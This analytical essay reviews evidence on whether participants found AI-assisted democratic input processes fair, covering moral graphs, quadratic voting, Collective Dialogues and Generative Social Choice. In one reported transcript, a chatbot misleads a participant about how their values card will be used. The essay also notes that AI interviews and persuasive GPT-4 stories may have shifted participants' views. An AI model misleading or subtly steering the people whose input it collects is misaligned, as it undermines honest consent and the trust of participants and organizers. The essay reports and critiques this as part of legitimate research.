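Thinking the process was fair is different from thinking the winning value is wiser. A participant might accept that their value lost fairly and still prefer it, as a voter can accept an election result without changing their mind. Another might be persuaded that a different value is wiser but still think that having 15 strangers read AI-written stories is a poor way to decide. The appendix also covers a smaller group because it includes only people whose value lost to another.

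I would rely on the results section's description of what people saw, because it is the fullest. By that description, the 89% figure is good evidence that people accepted how their value compared with two others, but not that they approved of the whole graph, with its 85 values and 100 arrows. It is even less a judgment of PageRank, because someone can assess their value's neighbors without knowing which value won or how the formula chose it.

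The researchers asked only moral graph participants about their value's position, so we can't compare the 89% with a Polis figure. They could have asked Polis participants a similar question by showing each their own statement, one that ranked above it and one that ranked below. Without that comparison, we don't know whether 89% is unusually high. Perhaps most people shown a small part of an orderly ranking would say their place in it was fair.

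### Other explanations for the higher ratings

The rule was only one of many differences between the two processes. Moral graph participants spent about 15 minutes with a chatbot that asked about their lives, restated their views and thanked them for their "invaluable" input. Polis participants voted on short statements by strangers. Moral graph participants also chose their own topic from three, while each Polis exercise had a single question. The researchers recruited the samples separately instead of randomly assigning people to a process. They also ran both processes after inventing the moral graph themselves, so they probably put more care into it, even if they didn't mean to favor it.

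Any of these could have raised the ratings. In an online discussion of the paper, *new paper on aligning ai with human values*, a reader's biggest question was whether the researchers had data on the effects of varying the process. Researchers could test this by giving everyone the same interview, combining the cards once with PageRank and once with a bridging score, and randomly assigning each person to see one of the results.

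The interview may also have changed the values it was meant to record. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports an experiment with 200 adults, some of whom discussed a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini before writing advice, while others read a fixed AI-generated response. The conversations temporarily shifted people's value priorities toward personal concerns. The study did not use values cards, but Moral Graph Elicitation deliberately steers people from general rules toward personal experience. A card that accurately describes what someone cares about after the interview might not describe what they cared about before it.

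People's approval of a card may also depend on how it is presented. In *AI and My Values* (2026), a language model inferred people's values from their casual chats. In a blind comparison, 75% of participants thought a chart based on a standard questionnaire represented them better than the model's result. I expect the moral graph interview to do better, because it was more focused than casual chat and people could correct their cards. Still, the interview participants approved a card that the chatbot had just written for them and explained, which is a much easier test than a blind comparison.

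In one published transcript, a Christian participant accepted a card called "Religious Adherence" but objected to encouraging people of other faiths to follow their own religions. The chatbot replied that the card "wouldn't be used to guide interactions with all users." The participant objected again and finally agreed to the card "but only with fellow Christians." But the Meaning Alignment Institute says its goal was one model that people around the world could all consider wise. The contexts attached to the arrows might have limited where the value applied, but the chatbot still misled the participant about how the organizers planned to use the card. This is only one conversation, but it means that at least one person approved their input while misunderstanding how it would be combined with other people's.

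The stories may also have influenced participants. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to present the change of values in each story as a plausible gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. The high agreement on the arrows may partly reflect GPT-4's skill at writing persuasive stories.

Edelman and colleagues raise a similar problem with methods that record values as ordinary text. They write that after a long conversation with an AI, it is hard to distinguish what people would have said themselves from suggestions they accepted, and their satisfaction may reflect "subtle manipulation." They believe a more structured format, such as the values card, helps guard against this. But a chatbot also writes the cards, so high satisfaction with them could have the same cause.

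In the later workplace-policy experiment by Fulay and colleagues, the display that raised perceived legitimacy included audio clips from other people's interviews. Moral graph participants also saw other people's values, with stories about why someone might adopt them. Seeing this material could have made them more accepting of the result, whatever rule was used to combine their input.

In the budget study by Anthis and colleagues, each participant tried every process in random order, which avoided the problem of separate samples. The two processes that began with an AI interview got different fairness ratings, which suggests that an interview isn't enough by itself and that what happened afterwards mattered to people. This makes it more plausible that people would care how a moral graph combines their cards, although neither process used a voting formula.

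The original team planned a much larger test, with 100 scenarios and participants from around the world, and then planned to train a model on the result. In *Wise AI*, Klingefjord describes a $5,550 grant toward fine-tuning an open-source model. But when Edelman and colleagues argued for the method in 2025, they still cited the original survey and listed whether the method can work with larger and more diverse populations as an open question.

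The 500 participants rated their moral graph without having used a model trained on it. The Meaning Alignment Institute expected satisfaction to fall once moral graphs had real consequences that some people disagreed with.

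## Did changing the voting rule change how democratic people found the process?

Changing the voting rule made some difference to how democratic people found the process, but giving everyone an equal share of voting power seems to have mattered more than the formula for counting votes. Unlike the comparison of the moral graph with Polis, Inclusive.AI took everyone through the same steps, then randomly assigned them to different voting rules. Differences between the groups' ratings should therefore come from the voting arrangements or from chance.

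### What participants voted on

In *From Experts to the Public*, an early version of their paper on political video, Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2024) recruited 114 US adults who used generative AI. They showed participants a six-minute clip from a 2020 presidential debate and ChatGPT's interpretation of it. Participants told a chatbot what they thought of the interpretation, then discussed it with one another. Some complained that ChatGPT had left out the fighting between Donald Trump and the moderator, while others were glad to skip the arguing.

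They then voted on whether the model should stay as it was, provide more specific facts, let users give feedback, or analyze the speakers' emotions.

Each participant divided tokens among these options, using either weighted voting (one vote per token) or quadratic voting (votes equal to the square root of the tokens spent on each option). The researchers also varied how they distributed the tokens. In two of the four groups, everyone had the same number. In the other two, 20% of the people, whom the researchers called early adopters, held 80% of the tokens.

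The design came from decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), online groups whose members often vote with blockchain tokens. A few large token holders can dominate a DAO, and quadratic voting is one way to limit their power.

### What the square root does

Suppose that ten people share 1,000 tokens, and each person puts all their tokens on a single option.

| | Tokens each | Weighted votes each | Quadratic votes each | Share of weighted votes | Share of quadratic votes |
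|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two early adopters | 400 | 400 | 20 | 80% | 50% |
| Eight other people | 25 | 25 | 5 | 20% | 50% |

Under weighted voting, an early adopter has 16 times as many votes as one of the others. Quadratic voting cuts that to four times as many, so two early adopters can still tie with eight of the others.

When everyone has the same number of tokens, the square root instead gives people more votes in total if they spread their tokens across several options. Someone with 100 tokens gets ten votes by putting them all on one option, or 20 by splitting them evenly among four, with five votes for each.

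Switching from weighted to quadratic voting can change the winner. Suppose ten people have 100 tokens each. Four put all their tokens on analyzing emotions, and the other six split theirs evenly between specific facts and user feedback. Under weighted voting, analyzing emotions wins with 400 votes to 300 for each of the others. Under quadratic voting, it gets 40 votes and each of the others gets about 42.

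The example complicates the team's reason for using quadratic voting, which was that it gives minorities more influence on issues they care about. It can do so compared with a ballot that gives each person one vote. But weighted voting also lets people put all their tokens on one option, and when everyone has the same number of tokens, it gives a determined minority more power than quadratic voting does. Quadratic voting helps people who have few tokens, but they may not be the people with unusual or strongly held views.

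### Which question produced which result?

After voting, participants rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Some were about the voting method and the distribution of tokens. Others drew on Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project that measures how democratic countries are.

A later version of the paper says most participants were satisfied whichever rule they used, and gives these averages:

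| | Equal tokens | 20% of people hold 80% of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic voting | 3.89 | 4.17 |
| Weighted voting | 3.96 | 3.93 |

The early version describes the numbers more specifically, as ratings of whether the process was good at maintaining order. Someone could easily find a vote orderly but unfair.

The voting rule made little difference to how democratic participants found the process. Ratings averaged 4.03 across the two quadratic voting groups and 3.95 for weighted voting. Both the highest and lowest ratings came from quadratic voting, the highest with unequal tokens and the lowest with equal tokens.

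This pattern does not fit the paper's most striking result, a positive interaction of 1.15 points between quadratic voting and equal tokens. An interaction measures whether two features together have a different effect from the sum of their separate effects. In the table, it is

(3.89 − 4.17) − (3.96 − 3.93) = −0.31.

The published figure is much larger and has the opposite sign, so it must come from another question. In the early version, Sharma and colleagues identify that question as one about whether the distribution of voting power could lead to unexpected outcomes.

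On that question, quadratic voting improved ratings by 0.48 points (P = 0.013) and equal tokens by 0.40 (P = 0.038). The P-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the feature had no effect. The later version describes these results as greater trust in the decision-making process, but the question did not mention trust.

In the printed questionnaire, participants rated the statement "I felt the voting power distribution can result in unexpected outcomes", so a higher rating would mean more concern. But the researchers interpret the positive coefficients as less concern. A chart in the later version words the statement the other way around, so they probably reversed the scale before analyzing it.

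If so, the coefficients imply that quadratic voting raised ratings by about 1.1 points when tokens were equal and by almost nothing when they were unequal. The arithmetic would suggest the opposite, since the square root protects people from large token holders only when there are some. Participants with equal tokens may have liked quadratic voting for another reason, or the 29 people in that group may just have given unusually favorable ratings.

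Even a solid result here would be weak evidence about fairness, because people may fully expect the early adopters to get their way and still object to it.

### Equal tokens had the clearest effect

The results on political equality are easier to interpret. Equal tokens raised participants' ratings of political equality by 0.81 points (P < 0.001), and quadratic voting raised them by 0.49 (P = 0.037). When the researchers allowed for an interaction between the two, equal tokens still raised the ratings by 0.75 points (P = 0.019) among people using weighted voting, which does not apply the square root.

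This is unsurprising, since when organizers give a fifth of participants four-fifths of the tokens, the others have an obvious reason to think the process is unequal. The result is still useful because it suggests that participants responded to how power was divided and that the questionnaire could detect their response.

For the unequal groups, however, the published results do not separate the ratings of people with many tokens from those of people with few. In a group of 30, about six people would have held most of the tokens and 24 the rest. If the six loved the process and the 24 disliked it, the average rating would not show that.

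The early version also reports that quadratic voting raised ratings of liberal democracy by 0.25 points (P = 0.036). This measure was based on two statements, one about whether AI models would operate without interference from their developers and one about whether participants felt free to give feedback without fear of repercussions. It is hard to see why the voting rule would affect either one. The later version does not report this result or the effect of quadratic voting on political equality.

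Several of the other democracy questions were also more about AI companies than the vote. For example, the measure of deliberative democracy included a statement that developers would put users' interests ahead of their own preferences. Ratings on that measure correlated with trust in AI companies (r = 0.44). Someone who already trusted the companies might have rated the process as more democratic whatever the voting rule.

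Sharma and colleagues report no significant difference in how fair participants in the political-video experiment found the quadratic and weighted voting methods themselves.

### Was the experiment large enough?

With 59 people using quadratic voting and 55 using weighted voting, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. Researchers often aim for an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% significance level. For groups of these sizes, the smallest effect that meets this standard is approximately

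*d* = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(1/59 + 1/55) ≈ 0.52,

where *d* is the difference between the groups' averages in standard deviations. Ratings of similar statements in the team's larger experiment had standard deviations of roughly 0.8 to 1.0. An effect of this size would therefore be about 0.4 to 0.5 points on the five-point scale.

Smaller effects could still matter to organizers. If quadratic voting improved perceived fairness by 0.2 standard deviations, an experiment of this size would have less than a one-in-five chance of finding a significant effect. Researchers would need about 390 people using each rule to detect it reliably. So the lack of a reported difference in fairness is weak evidence that participants found the rules equally fair.

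Interactions are even harder to detect, because they depend on differences among all four groups, which had 27 to 30 people each. An interaction would have to be a little over one standard deviation to meet the same standard. When a small experiment finds a significant effect, it tends to overestimate the effect's size, because smaller estimates would not have reached significance.

The questionnaire also measured many outcomes, which makes false positives more likely. It had 11 statements about the decision process and voting arrangements, plus nine measures of democracy. Testing all 20 for an effect of the voting rule and an effect of the token distribution would take 40 tests, and you would expect about two significant results at the 5% level even if neither feature had any effect. Sharma and colleagues do not describe a correction for this. The quadratic voting results with P-values of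 0.036 and 0.037 could easily be false positives, but chance is a much less plausible explanation for the effect of equal tokens on political equality.

### Did people react to a different result?

Participants' preferences were similar in all four groups. On average, they gave the largest share of their tokens to providing more specific facts:

- 43% with quadratic voting and equal tokens
- 33% with quadratic voting and unequal tokens
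- 39% with weighted voting and equal tokens
- 40% with weighted voting and unequal tokens.

The vote was close only in the second group, where analyzing emotions received 31%. Differences in the ratings are therefore unlikely to have come from one group getting a popular result and another an unpopular one. Some people probably completed the survey before there was a final result, since voting stayed open for 48 hours and participants had 24 hours to finish after signing in.

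These percentages give every participant equal weight, so they describe what people wanted rather than the final count. Sharma and colleagues observe that the gap between user feedback and analyzing emotions was narrower in the unequal groups, and suggest that early adopters may have influenced the outcome. But equally weighted percentages cannot show the effect of early adopters' extra tokens. The people in those groups may have had slightly different preferences.

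### What the larger experiment found

The team had already tried the same four arrangements with more people. *Inclusive.AI*, a grant report to OpenAI by Sharma, Kwon and colleagues, describes an experiment with 183 participants. *Democratic governance through DAO-based deliberation and voting for inclusive decision making* (Sharma, Potter and colleagues, 2026) later reported results for 177.

The researchers recruited people from groups they thought AI developers had neglected. Of the 177 participants, 102 were from countries in the Global South, such as Bangladesh, India and Pakistan, and 75 were blind people in the United States. The topic was gender stereotypes in images made by OpenAI's image generator, DALL·E, which had responded to the prompt "A nurse helping a CEO" with a female nurse and a male CEO. Participants voted on how it should respond to that prompt: keep the model as it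 was, use more information about the user, track and apply the user's preferences, or add specific tags to requests.

The table compares the main results of the two experiments. Positive numbers are favorable, so I reversed the sign for unexpected outcomes in the image experiment.

| Effect on participants' ratings | Images, 177 people | Political video, 114 people |
|---|---|---|
| **Quadratic instead of weighted voting** | | |
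| Fairness of the voting method | +0.39 (P = 0.037) | None reported |
| Political equality | +0.26 (P = 0.058) | +0.49 (P = 0.037) |
| Liberal democracy | −0.21 (P = 0.059) | +0.25 (P = 0.036) |
| Participatory democracy | −0.22 (P = 0.044) | None reported |
| Civil liberties | −0.20 (P = 0.022) | None reported |
| **Equal instead of unequal tokens** | | |
| Less concern about unexpected outcomes | +0.97 (P < 0.001) | +0.40 (P = 0.038) |
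| Political equality | None reported | +0.81 (P < 0.001) |
| Electoral democracy | +0.28 (P = 0.001) | None reported |

The fairness result is the best evidence that the rule itself mattered. People who used quadratic voting rated their method about 0.4 points fairer than people who used weighted voting did. But the P-value for this difference is not very low for a study with so many questions, and the same effect was not reported for the second experiment.

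The results for democracy are less favorable to quadratic voting. It scored lower on participatory democracy and civil liberties in the image experiment, and the estimates for liberal democracy have opposite signs in the two experiments. This difference in sign may reflect real differences in how people reacted, since the participants and topics were different, but the effects are small enough that chance could also explain it.

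The evidence for equal tokens is more consistent. They made people less concerned about unexpected outcomes in both experiments and improved ratings of electoral democracy in the image experiment. In the political-video questionnaire, that measure covered whether the vote was free and fair and whether all users had the right to vote.

Some evidence suggests that quadratic voting and equal tokens worked well together. In the image experiment, Sharma and colleagues found a positive interaction between them of 0.62 points (P = 0.003) on whether the voting method was a meaningful way for people to include their voice, and a similar interaction for deliberative democracy (0.60, P = 0.033). These results support the grant report's conclusion that people found this combination the most democratic, but they don't explain why.

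The 2026 paper also claims that both quadratic voting and equal tokens made the process seem more orderly, but it reports negative coefficients for both (−0.33 and −0.31). Unless the researchers reversed the scale, these coefficients indicate the opposite. Another claim is that quadratic voting gave marginalized people significantly more influence than a traditional one-person-one-vote system would have. None of the four groups used such a system, so the experiment could not have shown this.

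Participants were generally very positive about the process. On a seven-point scale, their average ratings were 6.23 for how enjoyable or meaningful it was and 5.80 for whether they would trust it to reflect public consensus on stereotypes in AI. These averages include the 86 people in the groups with unequal tokens, so a very unequal vote evidently didn't prevent high average satisfaction with the whole exercise.

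### What people liked about the voting

Most of the published comments praise being able to divide tokens among several options, which both rules allowed. One participant in the political-video experiment liked being able to "specify the importance of each option rather than sacrifice one for the other." Another said weighting made it easier to decide, and put most of their points on the speakers' tone and style. Some people felt the vote limited how much interest they could express in their lower priorities.

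One participant singled out the formula, saying they liked "the square thing" because someone with more tokens would not get proportionately more votes. Quadratic voting is designed to have this effect, so at least one participant understood the rule and thought it was fairer for that reason.

In the image experiment, a participant who was new to quadratic voting called it one of the fairest voting experiences they had had. The 2026 paper quotes them as adding, "It treated everyone equally and no one had special influence." The grant report prints what appears to be the same comment without that explanation.

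The comments also show that approval of a voting method has limits, since some participants doubted that companies would act on the result.

### How well does OpenAI's summary fit?

In January 2024, OpenAI wrote in a one-sentence summary of the team's findings that methods that show how strongly people feel and give everyone an equal say "are perceived as more democratic and fair." The political-video paper came out months later, so the summary was probably based on the image experiment.

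The claim about an equal say is well supported, although the evidence is stronger for some measures of democracy than for fairness. The claim about strength of feeling goes beyond what the experiments tested. They compared two ways of counting tokens, but participants in every group could show how strongly they felt by giving more tokens to the options they preferred.

To test OpenAI's claim, the Inclusive.AI team would have needed another group whose members could choose only one option, or could approve several without saying which mattered most. The team considered adding single-choice and approval voting, but decided the extra groups would require too many participants. Experiments on voting in city budgeting have compared a wider range of ballots.

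The summary also leaves out the square root, the main difference between the two rules. Weighted voting with equal tokens lets people show how strongly they feel and gives everyone an equal say, so it fits OpenAI's description as well as quadratic voting does.

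## How did participants in other OpenAI-funded projects judge consensus, majority votes and multiple statements?

Most participants in Collective Dialogues trusted the process, and most people who read the statements from Generative Social Choice found one that captured their opinion. But neither team asked them whether its rule for combining opinions was fair, and several other teams in OpenAI's grant program provided even less evidence on that question.

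### How Collective Dialogues turned answers into a policy

Konya and colleagues developed three policies for AI assistants, on medical advice, vaccines, and wars and conflicts. For each policy they held three dialogues on Remesh, a platform where people answer questions in their own words and vote on one another's answers. In the first dialogue, 250 to 300 people learned about the issue, discussed it in writing and suggested how an assistant should behave. In the second, a similar number commented on a draft policy. In the third, about 1,000 people voted on the finished policy.

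Participants said whether they agreed with responses and chose between pairs of them. Nobody could read every response, so a machine learning model predicted how each person would have voted on the ones they hadn't seen. Most of the "votes" behind the results were these predictions. Participants cast nearly 100,000 votes, while over a million were possible, since each policy drew about 5,000 responses and roughly 250 people or more could have voted on each.

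To find points of consensus, the organizers scored each response by its lowest estimated agreement in any demographic group. A screenshot from the vaccine dialogue includes two responses with the same overall support:

| Response | Everyone | Under 34 | 55 and over | Women | Lowest of the groups shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give people all the available information and refer them to the CDC, the US public health agency | 55% | 46% | 63% | 58% | 46% |
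| Steer clear of the topic and leave it to professionals | 55% | 55% | 57% | 51% | 51% |

A simple count can't separate the two. The lowest-group score puts steering clear of the topic ahead, because people under 34 were less keen on the other response. (The screenshot doesn't show every group, so the final scores may have been lower.)

GPT-4 drafted policy clauses from the highest-scoring responses. For each clause, the software then found the response that best supported it and estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how strongly the clause followed from that response. It multiplied this estimate by the level of agreement with the response in the group that agreed with it least. For example, a clause about linking to reputable medical sources scored 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. These scores determined the order of the clauses, but the facilitators also wanted the ones they picked to be varied and coherent.

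Experts the facilitators knew personally suggested revisions. In the second dialogue, participants said what worried them about the draft and gave reasons for and against supporting it. The facilitators used these comments to revise the policy again and gave the final voters a selection of the most widely shared reasons on each side.

In the final vote, each policy had between 75% and 81% support overall and at least 70% in every demographic group. But the vote measured support for a finished text, and Konya and colleagues describe no minimum level of support for individual clauses. The least popular clause in the medical policy stayed in with 63% support. It barred assistants from giving a diagnosis or treatment advice in response to general medical questions.

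### Did trust grow as the process went on?

At the end of each dialogue, participants said how much they agreed with three statements about the process. The table shows the percentage who agreed with each statement, for the three policies combined.

| Statement | First dialogue | Second dialogue | Third dialogue | Published overall figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The experience was enjoyable or meaningful | 85% | 87% | 89% | 87% |
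| They would trust the process to create a policy reflecting informed public consensus | 69% | 76% | 82% | 75% |
| Their contributions would end up in the appropriate place and be used appropriately | 78% | 77% | 82% | 79% |

Trust was higher in each successive dialogue, but this doesn't show that individual participants became more trusting over time. Konya and colleagues recruited a sample for each dialogue and added the samples together to get the total number of participants, so the ratings mostly come from different people. They don't say whether they excluded earlier participants, so some people may have taken part more than once.

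The samples are large enough that chance is unlikely to explain the rise in trust, and the difference in tasks is a more likely explanation. People in the first dialogue judged a process that had not yet produced anything, while people in the third had just read a complete policy, which most of them supported. Liking that policy was an obvious reason to say they would trust the process to create one. Support for the policies also rose after participants went through them clause by clause, so spending time on the details may have made people more favorable in general.

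The format could also have affected the ratings. In a live dialogue, participants saw what share of the group agreed with their own response, along with a selection of other people's. Participants who completed a dialogue in their own time did not get this feedback. Konya and colleagues used both formats but do not report the ratings separately, so we can't tell whether seeing some of the results increased trust.

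The overall trust figure of 75% appears to be a simple average of the three dialogues, which gives the 850 people in the first as much weight as the 3,000 in the last. If every person counted equally, overall trust would be about 79%.

The statement about appropriate use is the closest to a question about how input was combined. It resembles the moral graph survey's question about where people's values ended up, but moral graph participants could see part of the result, while Collective Dialogues participants were making a prediction. In the third dialogue, 82% expected the organizers to use their contributions appropriately in creating the policy, even though the published process had no further round of revision. They may have counted their votes as contributions, or they may just have had a good impression of the organizers.

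Participants also rated the process from a fairly general description. Before the questions in the second dialogue on wars and conflicts, the organizers explained that they had identified points of consensus from an earlier session, written an initial policy and asked experts to refine it. They did not mention the lowest-group score, the predicted votes or GPT-4, so participants who would have objected to one of these did not know to give a lower rating.

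### The people who lost the vote

OpenAI reports that a few people in every Collective Dialogues session firmly believed that AI assistants should never be barred from answering a question, whatever the reason. Because the group was small, majority voting led to outcomes its members strongly disagreed with.

OpenAI does not say how small the group was, and the final votes give only a rough idea. One clause required assistants to refuse information about weapons, explosives or killing people when someone could use it to commit violence. It had 90% support, so at most 10% of voters opposed it. The clause against diagnoses and treatment advice had 63% support, but some of the other 37% may have been undecided or wanted a stricter rule.

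It is not clear which votes OpenAI had in mind, since the organizers used the lowest-group score to choose responses for the first draft. But using that score would not have protected this minority either, unless its members were concentrated in one demographic group. For example, if 80 out of 1,000 people oppose every restriction, and they make up 8% of every demographic group, then a restriction that everyone else supports has a lowest-group score of 0.92 and looks like a point of consensus.

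Polis groups people by how they voted. If the 80 opponents formed their own group under that method, the score would fall to zero. This would in effect give 8% of participants a veto, which the other 92% might reasonably consider unfair. Bridging rules can protect a minority only if the organizers or their software recognize it as a group, and the rules may then protect it more than most participants would accept.

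Konya and colleagues suggest a more flexible formula, which allows organizers to choose how much extra weight the least supportive group should get:

*R* = Σ *w*ⱼ*a*ⱼ / Σ *w*ⱼ, with *w*ⱼ = *e*^(α(*b* − *a*ⱼ)) × *s*ⱼ^β

Here *a*ⱼ is agreement in group *j*, *s*ⱼ is that group's share of the population, and *b* is the lowest agreement in any group. Raising α gives more weight to groups with low agreement, and raising β gives more weight to large groups. Suppose a proposal has 90% agreement in a group with 90% of the population, and 40% agreement in a group with the other 10%.

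| Setting | Score | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0, β = 1 | 0.850 | Every person counts equally |
| α = 0, β = ½ | 0.775 | Small groups get some extra weight |
| α = 5, β = 0 | 0.438 | The least supportive group counts most |
| α → ∞, β = 0 | 0.400 | Only the least supportive group counts |

The same opinions can therefore produce a score that suggests either broad or minority support, depending on the formula. Konya and colleagues consider the choice of formula an open question and say the answer may depend on the situation. Participants could have helped answer it, but none of the three statements they rated covered the choice of formula.

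*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research on AI and blockchains, lists the difficulty of combining opinions on polarizing issues among the challenges that such experiments revealed. A better formula for combining opinions might not help much with a group like this one. Its members objected to restrictions in principle, so they would have disliked any restriction, whichever formula produced it.

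Someone who opposes all restrictions doesn't necessarily think the vote was unfair. They might accept that they lost, or they might think a majority has no right to decide what other people can ask. People in the third dialogue both rated the process and voted on the policy, so Konya and colleagues could have reported how much the policy's opponents trusted the process, but they published only the combined figures.

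One clause said that the organizers should regularly expand and update the policy as new issues arise and AI improves, which may have made losing easier to accept. Support for the clause averaged 85% across the three policies, so even people who were unhappy with the current text may have liked that it could change.

### Did people accept the AI's part in the process?

OpenAI also says the Collective Dialogues team found that combining AI with non-AI steps, such as expert curation of AI-written clauses or a final vote, made the process efficient and that the public still saw it as trustworthy and legitimate. The trust ratings support part of this, since most participants gave good ratings to a process that relied heavily on AI.

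But the team did not compare it with a process that used only AI or no AI, so the ratings don't show that the human steps caused people's trust. Before the questions, the team told participants about the experts and the earlier public session, but not that GPT-4 had written the clauses. This may also have affected their ratings. People in the third dialogue may have heard about the AI when they learned something about how the policy had been developed, but Konya and colleagues do not say so.

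Telling people about the use of AI might have lowered the ratings. In the same summary, OpenAI reports that some participants in the grant projects were nervous about the use of AI in writing policy and wanted to know when and how organizers used it. The budget experiment by Anthis and colleagues was better designed for this question, because its participants knew they were dealing with AI and rated several ways of using it.

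### A list that gives each large group a place

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) describes a process that produces a short list of statements, each representing an equal share of the participants, rather than seeking a single consensus. The statements can contradict one another. With 100 people and five statements, each statement represents 20 people, and any 20 people with sufficiently similar opinions have a claim to one of the statements.

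They call their guarantee balanced justified representation. Suppose there are *n* people and *k* statements. The organizers assign each person *i* to a statement ω(*i*), with the same number of people for each statement, give or take one. The list meets the standard if they can do this in such a way that there is no group of people *S*, alternative statement α and rating θ for which all of the following are true:

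- *S* contains at least *n*/*k* people.
- Everyone in *S* would give α a rating of at least θ.
- Everyone in *S* would give their assigned statement a rating below θ.

A group large enough to deserve a statement should not be able to name one that every member would rate above a certain level if they all rate their assigned statements below that level.

An invented example has six people and three places on the list, so two people are enough to claim a place. Four people want strict privacy rules and would rate each of three privacy statements 4 out of 4, but "personalize freely" only 1. The other two would rate the privacy statements 1 and "personalize freely" 4.

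If the organizers choose the three statements with the highest total ratings, all three are about privacy, because each privacy statement gets 18 points and "personalize freely" gets 12. This list fails because the two people who want free personalization rate that statement at 4 but get only statements they rate at 1. Replacing one of the privacy statements with "personalize freely" solves the problem, since the other four people still have two privacy statements and these two have the one they want.

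The requirement for equal groups also prevents the opposite mistake. If the list had one privacy statement and two versions of "personalize freely," everyone could find something they liked, but a third of the people would have two-thirds of the list. With equal groups, only two of the four privacy supporters can be assigned to the privacy statement, so the other two can claim another place on the list.

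*Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) describes a different goal, giving as many people as possible at least one idea they approve of. The list with one privacy statement would do well on that measure. Fish and colleagues care about both whether an opinion appears and how much of the list it gets.

The guarantee does not protect every individual. If only one of the six people wanted free personalization, that person would have no claim. A group of exactly the required size also loses its claim if one member gets a suitable statement. For example, a list for 100 people could leave 19 members of a group of 20 unhappy and still meet the guarantee.

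To build the list, the process orders each statement's ratings from highest to lowest and picks the statement whose 20th rating is highest, so that at least 20 people like it as much as possible. It adds that statement, removes the 20 people who like it most, and repeats the search among the rest. Fish and colleagues prove that this method meets their standard for every possible statement, as long as the AI can always find the best statement and predict people's ratings perfectly.

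Real models can't do either. In the pilot, GPT-4 wrote several candidate statements in each round, and the team used predicted ratings to choose among them. A later version of the paper tested how well a newer model predicted people's ratings of statements about abortion. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale, and when two ratings differed, it ranked them in the right order 86.7% of the time. These predictions are accurate enough to be useful, but the mathematical guarantee no longer strictly applies.

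### How many people felt the list captured their opinion?

In November 2023, the team asked 100 US residents how far chatbots should personalize their answers. Participants explained in their own words what rules they wanted and why, and rated six example statements. The process then produced five statements. Four were about privacy or control over personal data, and the fifth was that the most important rule is to avoid false or misleading information.

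A new sample of 100 people, not the original participants, rated these statements. The team matched each person to one of the five statements, with 20 people per statement. Seventy-five said their matched statement captured their opinion "perfectly" and 18 said "mostly," for a total of 93, with a margin of error of about five percentage points.

Using a new sample was a good way to test whether the list worked for people who had not helped create it. But because the sample was new, the 93% figure doesn't measure how the people whose opinions went into the list felt about the way the AI combined them.

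The matching raised the figure somewhat, because the team knew people's ratings when it decided which statement should represent each person. Fish and colleagues also point out that each group clearly preferred its own statement to the other four. The matching accounts for some of this preference too, but the differences should have been small if the statements had been interchangeable.

People might have been nearly as happy with any sensible list about privacy. The later abortion study is more informative because the team compared its list with another one. At most six people preferred any single statement from the other list to the one assigned to them from the team's list. In the reverse comparison, up to 12 people preferred a single statement from the team's list to the one assigned to them from the other list. This suggests that the team's method improved on the alternative, although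 the topic was not AI behavior.

Of the seven people who felt less well represented in the chatbot study, four did not trust companies to respect users' privacy choices or keep their data safe. Three thought the benefits of using all available data outweighed the privacy risks, and at least three doubted that chatbots could identify the truth. Some gave more than one reason. Fish and colleagues say these responses give no reason to doubt that the list is representative, because the guarantee covers only large groups with similar opinions.

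That is correct by their definition, but the people who wanted fewer limits on the use of data were in much the same position as the minority in Collective Dialogues. A five-statement list can represent a minority of 20% but not one of 3%. Organizers could include smaller groups by making the list longer, but people would then have to read more.

The 93% measures whether people felt represented by a statement, not whether they found the rule fair. Participants in the second survey read background on chatbots and then rated the statements. They were not asked about equal groups, predicted ratings or the right of 20 people to a place. Someone could feel that a statement captured their opinion perfectly and still object to having GPT-4 write it.

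People could also approve of the rule without feeling represented. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) notes that when AI writes the statements people vote on, voters may feel that none of the options represents them, even if the count is fair. Both the choice of options and the count can be unfair, and organizers can't tell from a high rating for the final statement which of the two people approved of.

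Fish and colleagues do discuss the legitimacy of the procedure itself. They consider the lack of transparency in AI systems perhaps their biggest challenge, and argue that asking people to rate the finished list helps because the AI has no part in that step. In the later version, they propose a stronger check for important decisions. Participants would also vote on statements written by other participants, and the organizers would adopt the AI's list only if none of those statements showed that a large enough group had been left out. This would let people challenge the result, but the team has not reported trying it.

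### What the 2025 follow-up added

Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, replaced the fixed number of statements with a limit on the total number of words. Under their rule, the space given to an opinion depends on how many people hold it. If nine out of ten people hold one view and the tenth holds the opposite, the majority view should get nine-tenths of the words. Two statements of equal length would cover both opinions but could mislead a reader about how common each one was. The paper also worked out how much of the guarantee still holds when the AI makes mistakes.

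They tested the method on three sets of reviews of birth control and obesity drugs, with 80 reviewers in each, and on comments by 41 people in a Polis discussion about improving the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky. The average rating for people's assigned statements was between 3.39 and 3.87 on a scale from 1 to 6. Four other methods averaged between 2.54 and 3.28. One of these was an adaptation of the original approach, with a fixed number of statements, and the new method scored clearly higher than it on three of the four data sets.

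However, an AI model produced all these ratings by predicting what each person would have thought. Boehmer and colleagues explain that asking the people themselves was not feasible with this data. They used separate instructions for the evaluation so that their method would not be tested against its own predictions, and found that the two sets of predictions had a relatively low correlation. That makes the test more independent, but it is unclear which predictions were closer to people's real opinions.

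The follow-up is therefore evidence that the method produces better lists by its own standard, but it adds nothing to the pilot's evidence about how people feel when they read one. According to *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, researchers have studied representative lists almost exclusively in academic work, so organizers have had few opportunities to learn how people respond to them.

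### What the remaining teams reported

Energize.AI built a platform called Aligned, where people could propose and rate guidelines for AI. OpenAI says that the process, like Collective Dialogues and Recursive Public, looked for proposals with strong support across polarized groups. Shaotran (2023) writes in *Aligned* that the platform produced "confidence and enjoyment" in its community, but people can feel both without having an opinion on how the platform combines ratings.

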